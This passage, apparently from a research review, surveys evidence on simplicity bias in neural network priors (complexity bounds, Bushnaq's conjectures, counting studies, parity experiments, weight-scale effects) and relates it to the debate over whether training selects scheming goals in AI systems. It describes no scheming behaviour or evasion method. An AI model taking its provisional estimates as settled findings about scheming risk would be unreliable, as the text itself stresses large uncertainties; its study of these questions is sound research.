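Alaskandarani and Dingle also measured how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. They guessed the simpler output and broke ties at random. Guessing at random every time would be right 50% of the time.

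| Map | Correct when random inputs generate the pair | Correct when the pair comes uniformly from the list of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The right-hand figures for the last three maps are probably too high, because partial sampling misses the rarest outputs. The transducer's 63% is the most reliable figure. It is also the most relevant to scheming, because people who compare two goals usually choose them for their meaning rather than drawing them from the prior.

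Much of the slack comes from peculiarities of each map. In the time series, a 1 marks a value above the series' average, so steady growth produces a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. This pattern was about a thousand times as common as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, which requires one sudden collapse, even though both had the same Lempel–Ziv score.

Alaskandarani and Dingle suggest that a biased coin may explain many of these cases, because many outputs consist of roughly independent parts. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a hundred heads in a row has probability 2⁻⁵¹ and a hundred tails has probability 2⁻¹⁷⁴. The two strings are equally simple, but their probabilities differ by about 122 bits. For a thousand flips the difference is about 1,220 bits, so the slack grows in proportion to output length. The entries of a network's truth table are far from independent, so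 these figures do not carry over directly, but the example shows that a simple map's slack can grow without limit.

Alaskandarani and Dingle regard rare simple outputs as a more serious problem for applications than the choice of universal machine. A different machine changes K by a fixed number of bits, which matters less for complex outputs, but the problem of rare simple outputs does not shrink in this way.

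### Rare outputs come from simple inputs

Dingle and colleagues found in 2019 that an output's slack depends on the inputs that produce it. For a neural network, the inputs in question are settings of the parameters. Their argument describes an input p of n bits in two steps. First specify the output x that p leads to, which takes about K(x) bits. Then give p's position in the list of all inputs that lead to x. That list has P(x) × 2ⁿ entries, so the position takes n + log₂ P(x) bits. The shortest description of p can't be longer than the two parts together, and rearranging gives

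P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x) − [n − K(p)] + O(1))

The bracketed term is the number of bits by which p can be compressed. An input with no pattern has K(p) ≈ n, so if even one such input produces x, then x lies near its ceiling. An output Δ bits below its ceiling can come only from inputs that are compressible by about Δ bits or more.

Dingle and colleagues tested this on maps small enough to enumerate. They folded all 4¹⁵ (about a billion) 15-letter RNA sequences, which produced 346 shapes. Two of the shapes had a complexity of 21.4 bits, but one was about 560 times as common as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated chemical bonds, which are hard to form, so only highly regular sequences fold into it. The most complex sequence that produced it scored 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 for the common shape.

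The transducer had a similar weakness. A string of fifteen 0s followed by fifteen 1s is simple, but producing it requires counting to fifteen, and a machine with five states has too little memory to count that far by itself.

Few inputs are compressible, which limits the total probability of outputs that fall far below their upper bounds. Only about one n-bit string in 2^Δ can be shortened by Δ bits. Dingle and colleagues conclude that all outputs at least Δ bits below their upper bounds together have probability at most 2^(−Δ+1+O(1)). At Δ = 20 that is about one in 500,000, ignoring the O(1) term. The totals they measured on eight maps, including a two-layer neural network, decreased with Δ roughly as predicted.

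This result should hold at any scale, so a randomly initialised large network will almost certainly compute a function near its ceiling. But the result limits only the total probability of all functions with a lot of slack, not the slack of a function chosen in advance. The only general limit on that is that any function which occurs has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, because at least one of the 2ⁿ parameter settings must produce it. The perceptron in the 2019 study had eight numbers of 3 bits each, so n was 24 and no function could have much more than 24 bits of slack. For the trillion-parameter model, n is 1.6 × 10¹³. The limit therefore allows far more slack in larger networks, whether or not simple functions have it.

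### Bushnaq's comparison of networks and programs

A proof that simple functions stay probable would need to show that networks favour short programs in roughly the way a universal machine does. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) is the most direct attempt at this. SLT is singular learning theory, which studies learning through the volume of parameter space, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity.

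Bushnaq begins with a Bayesian learner that treats every string of T bits as a program and gives each the same prior probability, 2^(−T). No term in the prior rewards short programs, but the learner favours them anyway. If T is 1,000 and a program needs only 200 bits, the other 800 can take any values. At least 2⁸⁰⁰ strings therefore compute the same function, which gives that function a prior probability of at least 2⁻²⁰⁰.

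Bushnaq next discards programs that exceed a set limit on memory or running time, which makes the learner computable. The learner may then be unable to represent the process that produced the data, so Bushnaq compares it with any program μ* that fits within the limits and predicts the data reasonably well:

total error ≤ C(μ*) + error of μ*

C(μ*) is the length of the shortest version of μ* that runs within the limits. Errors are measured in bits and summed over all the examples. Changing to a different universal machine adds the length of a simulator for the old machine, provided the new one has a little more time and memory.

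Bushnaq then replaces programs with a neural network whose parameters have a uniform prior over a large box. For any setting of the parameters w* and any tolerance ε, the error over N examples satisfies

total error ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + error of w*

Here C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of the box in which networks match w* to within ε on every possible input. Because the networks must match on every input, the result still applies when the inputs change after training. Standard singular learning theory assumes that the inputs stay the same.

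The two formulas look alike, but C(μ*) measures program length and C(w*, ε) measures volume in parameter space. Bushnaq's proof for networks applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it cannot show that functions with short programs occupy large volumes. Two conjectures, if true, would connect the measures.

Under Conjecture 1, the learner that uses programs does nearly as well as the one that uses networks. Its extra loss is the length of a program that runs the network, plus a small allowance for rounding. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a related result for machines without a time limit. They construct a single program that picks parameters at random, in finer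 and finer detail, while it prints data. For any dataset, the probability that the program prints it is within a factor of about 5 of the probability the model assigns to it, averaged over the model's prior. A universal machine running random programs must therefore give the dataset at least that probability, reduced by a factor that depends only on the program's length. Their theorem doesn't address the reverse direction, which is harder.

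Conjecture 2 is the reverse, that the learner that uses networks does nearly as well as the one that uses programs, with a penalty equal to the number of bits needed to write a universal machine into the network's weights. Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because some, such as a family of polynomials, cannot simulate a universal machine. It might hold for architectures that can, such as recurrent networks or transformers that use chain of thought.

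Bushnaq originally thought that the ability to simulate a universal machine would be enough, but the proof for transformers ran into problems. A universal machine never reads the spare bits after a program, so they can take any values. A network's spare weights still take part in its calculations, and it is hard to design a network in which they can take any values without having an effect. In Bushnaq's attempts so far, each bit of program length uses up more than one bit of parameter volume.

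### What a proof would establish

A successful proof along these lines would provide the missing lower bound:

P(f) ≥ 2^(−C(f) − c)

P(f) is now the probability that a network matches f to within the tolerance, and c is the number of bits needed to write the universal machine into the weights. The exponent would be 1, in true bits, for every function with a short and reasonably fast program, and the constant would not depend on the function.

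The difficulty Bushnaq currently faces would change the exponent. If each bit of program used 1.1 bits of volume, the probability of a function with a million-bit program could fall 100,000 bits further below its upper bound than the conjecture allows. A small inefficiency in the construction would therefore greatly weaken the guarantee for functions with long programs, though their true probability could be higher than any particular construction shows.

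Even with an exponent of exactly 1, we could conclude little from the result about which of two functions of similar complexity is more probable. To show that the simpler one is, we would have to compare its lower bound with the other's upper bound, and c would not cancel. The bounds would guarantee that the simpler function is more probable only if the difference in complexity exceeded c plus the O(1) term. Suppose, for example, that writing a universal machine into the network fixes 1,000 weights to 8 bits of precision each. Then c is 8,000 bits, or 400 times a 20-bit difference between two goals.

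Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out a related problem with universal priors in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With a suitable choice of universal machine, such a prior can distribute its probability in any way over strings up to a given length. An apparent match between a small network's prior and a universal prior is therefore weak evidence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) goes further and argues that treating the network prior as a stand-in for the universal one "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful".

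### Whether larger networks have less slack

Dingle and colleagues attribute simple outputs with low probability to the limited computing power of the maps, since universal machines do not have such outputs. This suggests that these outputs should become less common as networks grow. For example, a perceptron cannot compute 00111100, but a network with one small hidden layer can, so the function's probability rises from zero to a positive value. A larger network can represent more programs, so it should be able to compute more simple functions.

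Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that wide feed-forward networks devote a disproportionately large share of parameter space to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Extra width therefore does not make those functions improbable. But small networks correspond roughly to small circuits, and a short program can require a huge circuit. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias toward simple functions extends to all short programs.

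Computing power is also not enough if the random inputs do not act as programs. Alaskandarani and Dingle give the example of a desktop computer running Python, which is universal for practical purposes. If someone uses it to fold random RNA sequences, the same simple shapes will still be rare, because only the sequence is random, not the code. The question for a large network is whether its random weights behave like random code or like random data for one fixed calculation.

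The strongest result linking short programs to networks is by Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*. They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, loops, simple conditions and basic arithmetic. For any program in the language and any limit N on the size of its inputs, they construct a feed-forward network that gives the same answers as the program. They then measure the network's description length with a code that records a repeated block once, together with the number of repeats. The length is at most of order

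L³V² ln B

where L is the number of statements, V the number of variables and B the largest value that any variable takes.

Suppose a program has labelled n random examples, and we choose the network with the shortest description among all those that fit them exactly. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that this network's expected error on new examples is at most of order L³V² ln B / n. This is because few networks have short descriptions, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit many examples by chance.

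One example is a program that tests whether a number is prime by multiplying together every pair of smaller numbers. The shortest network that fits n labelled numbers up to N has an error of order (ln N)/n, although nobody designed it to recognise primes. Only about 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N are prime, so always answering "not prime" gives an error of about 1/ln N. The network therefore has a much lower error than this once n is much larger than (ln N)², which is about 190 when N is a million.

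This shows that large networks can contain short solutions and that choosing the shortest one works, but not that random weights or ordinary training would find it. The description is short because repeated parts add little to its length, but random initialisation doesn't make repeats any more likely. A feed-forward network cannot loop, so it needs a new copy of the loop's body for each pass. For numbers up to 1,000, the prime program makes about a million passes. If random weights had even a 50% chance of getting each copy right, the chance of getting them all right would be about 2^(−1,000,000). A network that memorised the thousand answers would be far more probable, but the amount of information it must store grows roughly in proportion to N, while the program's description grows only with ln N. In such a network, the function's probability could depend much more on the size of its table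 than on the length of its program.

Architectures that reuse the same weights at every step, such as recurrent networks and transformers with chain of thought, need those weights specified only once. Bushnaq hopes to prove Conjecture 2 for these two architectures. For looped transformers, Musat shows that the best solution under weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, compresses the data about as well as the single most probable program under the universal prior.

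That result concerns only the best solution, and Musat doubts that the full distribution over functions matches the universal distribution. So no one has yet proved that random weights make every simple function probable, even in the architectures where a lower bound looks most plausible.

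## Counts on small maps and small networks

No proof gives the exponent, the constant or the slack for a real network, so researchers have measured what they can by drawing inputs at random, recording each output, and plotting how often an output appears against its complexity score. The method works only when outputs repeat, which limits it to small systems.

### Four maps from 2018

In 2018 Dingle and colleagues published constants for four maps, none of them a neural network. Two are the RNA and trading maps described earlier. The third is a model of the circadian clock with nine differential equations and 15 parameters, each with eight possible values. Its output records whether the concentration of one product is rising or falling at each of 50 time steps. The fourth uses plant-growth grammars, known as L-systems, which apply a short rewriting rule to draw a branching shape. Its output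 records the ups and downs of a walk along the branches.

| Map | Output string (bits) | Inputs used | a | b | Share of outputs that half the inputs produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding, 55 letters | 110 | 20,000 random sequences | 0.32 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |
| Circadian clock | 50 | 1 million random settings | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Trading model | 40 | 1 million random runs | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6% |
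| Plant-growth grammars | varies | all valid rules of up to nine symbols | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

Dingle and colleagues computed these four slopes from the slope formula rather than fitting them to the measured probabilities. For the clock and the grammars, they took the number of outputs and the highest complexity score from a full enumeration of inputs. In the trading model, every 40-bit string is a possible output. For RNA, they used an earlier estimate of the number of shapes and the highest score among 250 random strings built to resemble RNA shapes.

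They used the data to set b. For the clock they fitted it directly. For the other three maps they took the most probable output among those with the most common complexity score, and used its probability to place the line. The experiment tested whether a line with a predicted slope would lie along the top of the points, and for these four maps it did. The slope formula failed on a simple matrix map, possibly because a large fraction of inputs gave a string of zeros, so they fitted the slope there.

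Random inputs mostly gave outputs near the line. For the clock, most of the sampled points lay within a factor of 10 to 100 of it, or about 3 to 7 bits. For RNA, Dingle and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a method that starts from a known shape and samples the sequences that fold into it. They used this instead of counting because there are about 10³³ sequences of 55 letters, so most shapes would never appear twice in a feasible sample.

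The slopes do not follow output length. The 40-, 50- and 110-bit strings have slopes of 0.60, 0.31 and 0.32. The grammars have the smallest slope, 0.13, because there are so few of them. Three symbols allow fewer than 30,000 rules of up to nine symbols, so 15 bits are enough to identify any output. The slope of 0.13 means that the compressor, which does not know the rules, assigns the most complex output nearly eight times that many bits.

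The values of b span 7.6 bits, a factor of nearly 200 in probability. With b = −4.38, the upper bound for the trading model is above 1 for every output that scores less than about 7 bits. A string of forty identical signals scores 5.3 bits, so the bound does not constrain the probability of the simplest strings.

### Longer outputs

In the Oxford group's early work, the RNA map comes closest to a scaling series. The bias was weak at around 10 letters. At 15 letters the downward trend was visible, but Dingle and colleagues had to fit both a and b to the data. Their work at 20 letters mainly concerned the simple inputs behind rare shapes. At 55 letters the predicted slope matched the data without fitting.

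This series shows that the bound gets cleaner with size, but it gives no trend in a because the slopes are on different scales. At 15 letters, Dingle and colleagues rescaled the complexity scores, which makes the expected slope 1. The slope of 0.32 at 55 letters is based on raw Lempel–Ziv bits.

The logistic map makes a better series, because the experimenter can choose the output length freely. Each run starts from a random number and a random μ, applies the formula n times, and writes a 1 whenever the value is at least 0.5. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* compares four lengths, with a million draws at each:

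| Steps (n) | Possible strings | Link between probability and complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | weak |
| 25 | 34 million | very clear |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | clear, with a long tail of rare strings |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | less clear, because the tail dominates |

At five steps, the Lempel–Ziv score is too coarse to separate the strings. The plot gets worse at 100 steps, although theory predicts a cleaner pattern because the O(1) terms matter less. Most of the strings that appear do so only once in a million draws, so they are plotted at a probability of one in a million even if their real probability is one in a trillion. The simplicity bias may be just as strong at 100 steps, but a million draws are too few to measure it.

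For 25 steps, the same paper compares a fitted slope with the predicted exponent, which is 1 because the paper rescales its complexity scores. The best-fitting upper bound had a slope equivalent to about 0.6 for the logistic map, 0.56 for a similar formula called the sine map, and 0.43 for another called the Gauss map. The paper describes the agreement for the logistic map as remarkably good, and a line with a slope of 1 does look reasonable on a plot that covers six orders of magnitude.

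Part of the gap may come from the sampling. With a = 1 and b = 0, the most complex strings should have probabilities near 2⁻²⁵, but a million draws are too few to measure probabilities below about 2⁻²⁰, which would make the complex end of the plot too high and the slope too shallow. The difference matters for the scheming debate because, for two outputs 20 bits apart, a = 0.6 gives odds of about 4,000 to 1, while a = 1 gives about a million to 1.

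### The seven-input network

The best-known count on a neural network comes from Valle Pérez and colleagues, who drew the weights of their seven-input network from several normal and uniform distributions. They sampled up to 10¹⁰ times from one distribution and 10⁷ times from the others, and the choice of distribution made little difference. They then ranked the resulting functions from most to least frequent.

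The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the probability of an item is inversely proportional to its rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N_O)

Here r is the rank and N_O is the number of possible functions, 2¹²⁸. The formula has no adjustable parameters. Since ln N_O is about 89, it gives the most common function a probability of 1.1% and the tenth most common 0.11%. If the law holds down to the last rank, the rarest function is about 3 × 10³⁸ times less likely than the most common one, which is the source of the paper's estimate of 39 orders of magnitude.

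Counting covered about ten of those 39 orders of magnitude. By the same formula, roughly 110 million functions have probabilities above 10⁻¹⁰, and together they hold about a fifth of the total probability. The rest belongs to functions so rare that ten billion draws would usually produce each of them at most once. Extending the result to the other 29 orders of magnitude assumes that Zipf's law still holds there, which nobody has checked by counting.

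Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against complexity using a smaller sample of 10⁸ draws. They removed every function that appeared only once, because such functions are misleading in the same way as the logistic map's tail. Probability fell with complexity under Lempel–Ziv and four other measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean expression. Some functions that the network produced had the highest possible Lempel–Ziv score, yet the network could learn them better than it could learn truly random tables. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that the network's bias follows a finer notion of complexity than Lempel–Ziv can detect.

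Zipf's law also implies values for a and b, by a short calculation that is not in the paper. About 2^K functions have descriptions shorter than K bits. If more probable functions are always simpler, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, and its probability is

P(f) ≈ 2^(−K) / ln N_O

This is the simplicity-bias formula with a = 1 and b = log₂(ln N_O). For seven inputs, b is 6.5 bits, and for twenty it would be 19.5 if the network could still express every function. On this account, the exponent a stays fixed as the truth table grows, and the constant b gains about one bit for each added input.

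Later work from the same group supports the exponent. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports a = 1 for networks on Boolean data at ordinary weight scales. Mingard also argues that neural network priors universally follow Zipf's law, and proves that a network can learn efficiently only if its prior follows this law.

### Adding parameters

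Valle Pérez and colleagues also use the Zipf curve, which depends only on the number of functions, to support their claim that extra parameters should hardly change P(f) once a network can express every function.

Their network is about the smallest that is guaranteed to qualify. Mingard and colleagues proved that a network with n Boolean inputs and l hidden layers can express every function if each layer has

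n + 2^(n − 1 − log₂ l) + 1

units. For seven inputs and two layers, this comes to exactly 40. For twenty inputs, it is 262,165 units per layer, or about 69 billion weights. The formula gives a sufficient width and smaller networks may manage, but an experimenter who wants to test the claim at twenty inputs would need a very large network.

The claim is mostly an inference. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared networks with up to eight hidden layers, using a million draws for each, and found that layers beyond the second shifted the distribution towards simpler functions while barely changing the range of expressible functions. So the prior depends somewhat on size, although the shift was modest compared with the 39 orders of magnitude.

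A larger gap in the argument is that Zipf's law fixes the list of probabilities but not which function has which probability. Two networks could have identical Zipf curves even if a function that is common in one is rare in the other.

### Transformers and the parity function

The parity function shows this kind of disagreement. It outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, and its program is very short at any input length. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Using five input bits, they drew ten million small LSTMs, with every weight uniform between −10 and 10, and ten million transformers. About one in 30,000 of the LSTMs computed parity, and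 none of the transformers did. There are 2³² functions of five bits, about 4.3 billion, so the LSTMs computed parity about 140,000 times as often as they would if all functions were equally likely.

Parity is therefore at least a hundred times rarer in these transformers than in these LSTMs, although its complexity is the same in both. If the upper bound is similar for the two architectures, parity's probability is at least 7 bits further below it in the transformers. The weights in this test were much larger than those used in practice, so the exact ratio may not hold for ordinary initialisation.

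The complexity measure in Mingard's thesis suggests why parity is hard for some networks. The thesis proves that each simplified fully connected network with discrete weights corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of AND conditions joined by ORs. A function's complexity is the length of its shortest such formula, and the prior falls exponentially with that length.

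The shortest formula for "copy the first input" is a single variable. Parity's formula must list every odd combination separately, because changing any one input changes the answer. This takes 64 conditions of seven variables each for seven inputs, and 524,288 conditions for twenty. The formula more than doubles in length with each added input, while the program for parity hardly changes. If larger networks of this type keep following formula length, parity will fall further below its ceiling as the input grows.

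Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested random networks on much longer inputs, of up to 200 bits. A truth table for 200 bits has 2²⁰⁰ rows, so no function would ever appear twice. Instead of counting functions, they measured each network's sensitivity. This is the chance that flipping one random input bit changes the output, and it can be estimated from a sample of inputs. Sensitivity is 1 for parity, around 1/2 for a random function, and 1/n for copying one of n inputs. They drew between 75 and 1,000 networks for each design.

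With large uniform weights, transformers clustered near zero sensitivity, while LSTMs were much higher, though still below 1/2. With the initialisation that practitioners use, both were low and transformers were somewhat lower. Transformers' average sensitivity fell as inputs got longer and networks got wider, while that of LSTMs stayed high at 200 bits. This is some evidence that the bias towards smooth functions survives scaling and may strengthen. But it gives no value for a or b, because sensitivity describes the output, not the output's probability. Low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but the reverse is false, since parity has low complexity and high sensitivity.

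### Training on parity

A function's probability at initialisation matters to the scheming debate only if it affects what training finds. Experiments on parity give a rough check of whether it does. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 random 40-bit strings. When the label was the parity of four of the bits, transformers generalised, even with 5 to 20% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs memorised the training set and guessed on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, the result reversed and LSTMs learned the task easily. The pattern fits the difference in sensitivity, but they say the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain it. They also found no such difference between the architectures on inputs of varying length, and on real sentiment data transformers did not end up with less sensitive functions.

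*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies learning when the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels. LSTMs generally failed, and transformers succeeded on only some functions. The paper argues that the bias towards low sensitivity makes transformers fundamentally less able to learn certain functions from noisy inputs, even when a model with the opposite bias could in principle learn them.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) on learning the parity of an unknown half of d input bits. The multilayer perceptron reliably learned d = 16 from 8,000 examples and d = 22 from 80,000. The transformer also learned d = 16 from 8,000 examples, but under a fixed limit of 10,000 training steps it got worse with more data, and with fresh examples at every step it failed above d = 10. When Paren increased the steps in proportion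 to the data, the transformer improved from d = 14 with 2,400 examples to d = 20 with 240,000. Transformers tolerated wrong labels better, while multilayer perceptrons were better at learning larger parities. The comparison is loose because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

One of these runs is relevant to the slack. With d = 18 and 2,400 examples, the transformer reached 99.3% accuracy on its training data and 53.7% on new data, which is close to guessing. It had fitted its training set, so slow optimisation does not explain its failure to generalise. Yet there are only 48,620 ways to choose nine of the 18 input bits, so 16 bits of information are enough to specify the correct parity.

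A Bayesian learner that is still guessing after 2,400 examples has lost about 2,400 bits, and the prior probability of the correct parity limits how much it can lose in total. If training worked like sampling from the prior, that probability would be roughly 2^(−2,400) or less, thousands of bits below the upper bound suggested by the parity's short description. The alternative is that training was very different from sampling from the prior. Paren's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either would undermine an estimate based on the function's description length and an exponent near 1.

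### How far counting can go

Each time a function's probability halves, counting it takes twice as many draws. Ten billion draws can detect functions with probabilities down to about 2⁻³³, and reaching 2⁻⁶⁰ would take about 10¹⁸. Counting can therefore confirm that common functions are simple and estimate the slope over the first 30 bits or so, but no increase in computing power will extend it to functions with million-bit descriptions.

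Measuring the spread of complexity scores across random draws, as Bhattamishra and colleagues did with sensitivity, needs far fewer samples because many outputs share the same score. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* recommends this as the quickest test for simplicity bias. The logistic map's outputs averaged 3.4 bits of complexity when μ ranged over its full interval and 16.4 bits when μ was fixed at 4, compared with 16.2 bits for 25 coin flips.

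This test should become more precise with scale, because when functions are long, even a tiny gap between a and c, the rate at which the number of functions grows, strongly tilts the total probability. With million-bit functions, a few dozen random networks would be enough to show the direction of the tilt. The test would need a proxy that recognises structure in such long outputs, which Lempel–Ziv may not do, and it would give only the difference between a and c, not a itself.

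Neither method can compare two functions chosen in advance unless both are common. Suppose two functions have probabilities of 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁰, so that the first is about a million times more likely. The spread of complexity scores gives no information about either one, and an experimenter trying to confirm the ratio by counting would have to draw about 10¹⁸ networks just to see the rarer function once.

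## Image classifiers and changes of network design

Counting is infeasible for large sets of images, so researchers testing the bound on them calculated probabilities instead and switched to a different complexity proxy. Other experiments, which kept the tables small and changed the network, show that the exponent depends heavily on the network's design.

### Probabilities without counting

CIFAR10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1,000 of them with a four-layer convolutional network, which scans images with small filters. With two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) ways to label the images. They drew random parameters, recorded the labelling each draw produced, and calculated how probable that labelling was.

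The calculation treats the network as a Gaussian process, which assigns jointly normal random values to any set of inputs. Each output of a network with random weights is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer. As the layers get wider, the outputs for several images approach a joint normal distribution. The architecture then affects the result only through the correlations between outputs, which a formula gives for every pair of images. The probability of a labelling is the probability that every output has the right sign. The outputs for two images are both positive 25% of the time if they are uncorrelated and 43% of the time if their correlation is 0.9. For 1,000 images there is no exact formula for this probability, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a numerical approximation called expectation propagation.

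This method can assign a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to a labelling, which is too small to detect by counting. It assigned lower probabilities to labellings with more complex decision boundaries, as the bound predicts.

The approximation is hard to check at this scale. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared it with real counts for 10 images of handwritten digits and a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. Ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings, so each common one appears many times. With 1,000 images this check is impossible, and a 1% error in the exponent of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ changes the probability by a factor of 32.

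For images, the result also depends on the variance of the random weights, which hardly mattered for the seven-input ReLU network. Valle Pérez and colleagues used their probabilities to calculate an upper limit on a trained network's error on new images. They then measured the weights of trained networks and found a variance about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With the smaller variance, the limit rose above 50%, which is too high to be useful when there are only two classes.

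### A different measure of complexity

For the photographs, Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced Lempel–Ziv with the critical sample ratio. An image counts as critical if some other input within a fixed small distance of it gets a different label, and the ratio is the share of images that are critical. They counted a Boolean input as critical if changing one of its bits changes the output.

The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and does not measure bits, so its slope cannot be compared with a Lempel–Ziv slope. With a largest score of 1, the slope formula would give a ≈ 128 for the seven-input network and a ≈ 1,000 for 1,000 images. The exponent would seem to rise about eightfold only because the table was longer.

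Multiplying the ratio by the length of the table would convert it to bits only if the ratio rose in proportion to description length, which it does not. The seven-input function that copies its first input scores 1, the maximum, because changing that input always changes the output, so every row is critical. Yet Lempel–Ziv gives this function only 21 bits, compared with about 180 for the most complex strings of that length. Parity also scores 1, while a function that outputs 1 on a single row and 0 elsewhere has only 8 critical rows out of 128 and scores 0.06.

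The two proxies broadly agree on the functions that random seven-input networks produce. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no such comparison between complexity measures for image datasets. Valle Pérez and colleagues published no value of a or b for the CIFAR10 images.

Even with a single proxy and a single network, the exponent is less certain than it may look. In an early version of their paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted an upper limit to the seven-input counts and got a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0 in raw Lempel–Ziv bits, whereas the slope formula gives a = 128/180, or about 0.7. The counts include only the common functions, so the fit covers about the first 27 bits of a range that extends to 128. At the complex end, the fitted line would allow a probability as high as 2⁻⁶⁸, but the average function has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, so a typical complex function must lie about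 60 bits below the line.

### Order and chaos

To find out whether simplicity bias causes good generalisation, researchers need networks with less of it. Such ReLU networks are hard to make, because the spread of the initial weights barely affects their simplicity bias. One reason is that doubling all the weights in a ReLU network without constant terms multiplies its output by a positive number, so the output keeps its sign and the network classifies every input as before.

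The tanh activation function behaves differently because it flattens out for large inputs. When the weights are small, different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, and a deep network gives nearly every input the same output. Physicists call this the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. For typical settings, the boundary between the two regimes lies near a weight scale σ_w of 1.

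In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 published version of their preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this transition to adjust the bias. Their network had seven Boolean inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. They drew 100 million sets of random weights at each of several values of σ_w from 1 to 8.

At σ_w = 1, the prior was almost identical to that of a ReLU network and followed Zipf's law. At σ_w = 4 and σ_w = 8, no function appeared twice in 100 million draws, so the counts could not be used to estimate a slope. Mingard and colleagues therefore compared the total probability at each level of complexity, P(K), which can be estimated from far fewer draws. At σ_w = 1 they found the nearly flat distribution described earlier, while at σ_w = 8 most of the probability was on complex functions.

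Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability of single functions at σ_w = 8 by dividing P(K) by the number of functions with complexity K. They extrapolated both quantities to simple functions that never appeared in their samples. This method, which they call crude, gave their figure of 10²⁵ for the advantage of the simplest functions. They checked the method on networks with five inputs, which can compute only about 4.3 billion functions, and observed directly that P(K) rises exponentially with K at σ_w = 8.

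The bias disappears in an extreme case that Mingard and colleagues consider, an infinitely wide tanh network whose depth and σ_w go to infinity. The correlation between the outputs for any two different inputs goes to zero, so each label is an independent coin flip. Every labelling of m inputs then has probability 2^(−m), which corresponds to a = 0. They write that it is an open question how fast the exponent falls as the network approaches this limit.

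The exponent can change with the network's design, even when the inputs, width and number of parameters stay the same. In true bits, it can be anywhere from 0 to about 1.

### What a weaker bias does to test error

Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of several target functions. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the remaining rows.

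On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 network. It usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network learned more complex ones. The gap in errors narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex targets.

A short formula accounts for most of this:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

Here P(K|S) is the probability that training on a set S of m examples produces a function of complexity K, and ε(K) is the average error of the few functions of that complexity closest to the target. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 2⁻⁶⁴ for one that is wrong on half of them. The error term depends only on the data, and P(K) depends only on the network. Their product predicted the complexities of the trained networks' functions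 well across targets and training set sizes.

The same experiments include simple functions that the network rarely produces. With five inputs, the pattern 1001 repeated eight times has low Lempel–Ziv complexity, but it did not appear in 100 million draws at σ_w = 1. The network also generalised poorly when trained on 16 of the pattern's 32 rows, and on five-input parity it did worse than guessing. Seven-input versions of both functions were learnable from 100 of the 128 rows, possibly because the training set covered so much of the table. Even at a well-chosen weight scale, some simple functions are therefore far less probable than their ceiling allows.

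### MNIST and CIFAR10

Mingard and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits. They trained fully connected tanh networks with up to ten hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images, until the networks classified every training image correctly. Error on new images rose with σ_w. It also rose with depth, because extra layers push a network with large weights further into the chaotic regime.

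To estimate the prior, they sampled 20,000 random networks and measured the critical sample ratio of each on 1,000 MNIST images. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer network greatly increased the probability of complex functions. They also randomized the labels of 25% or 50% of the training images, which makes the target function more complex. The less biased network then trailed the more biased one by a smaller margin, as in the Boolean experiments.

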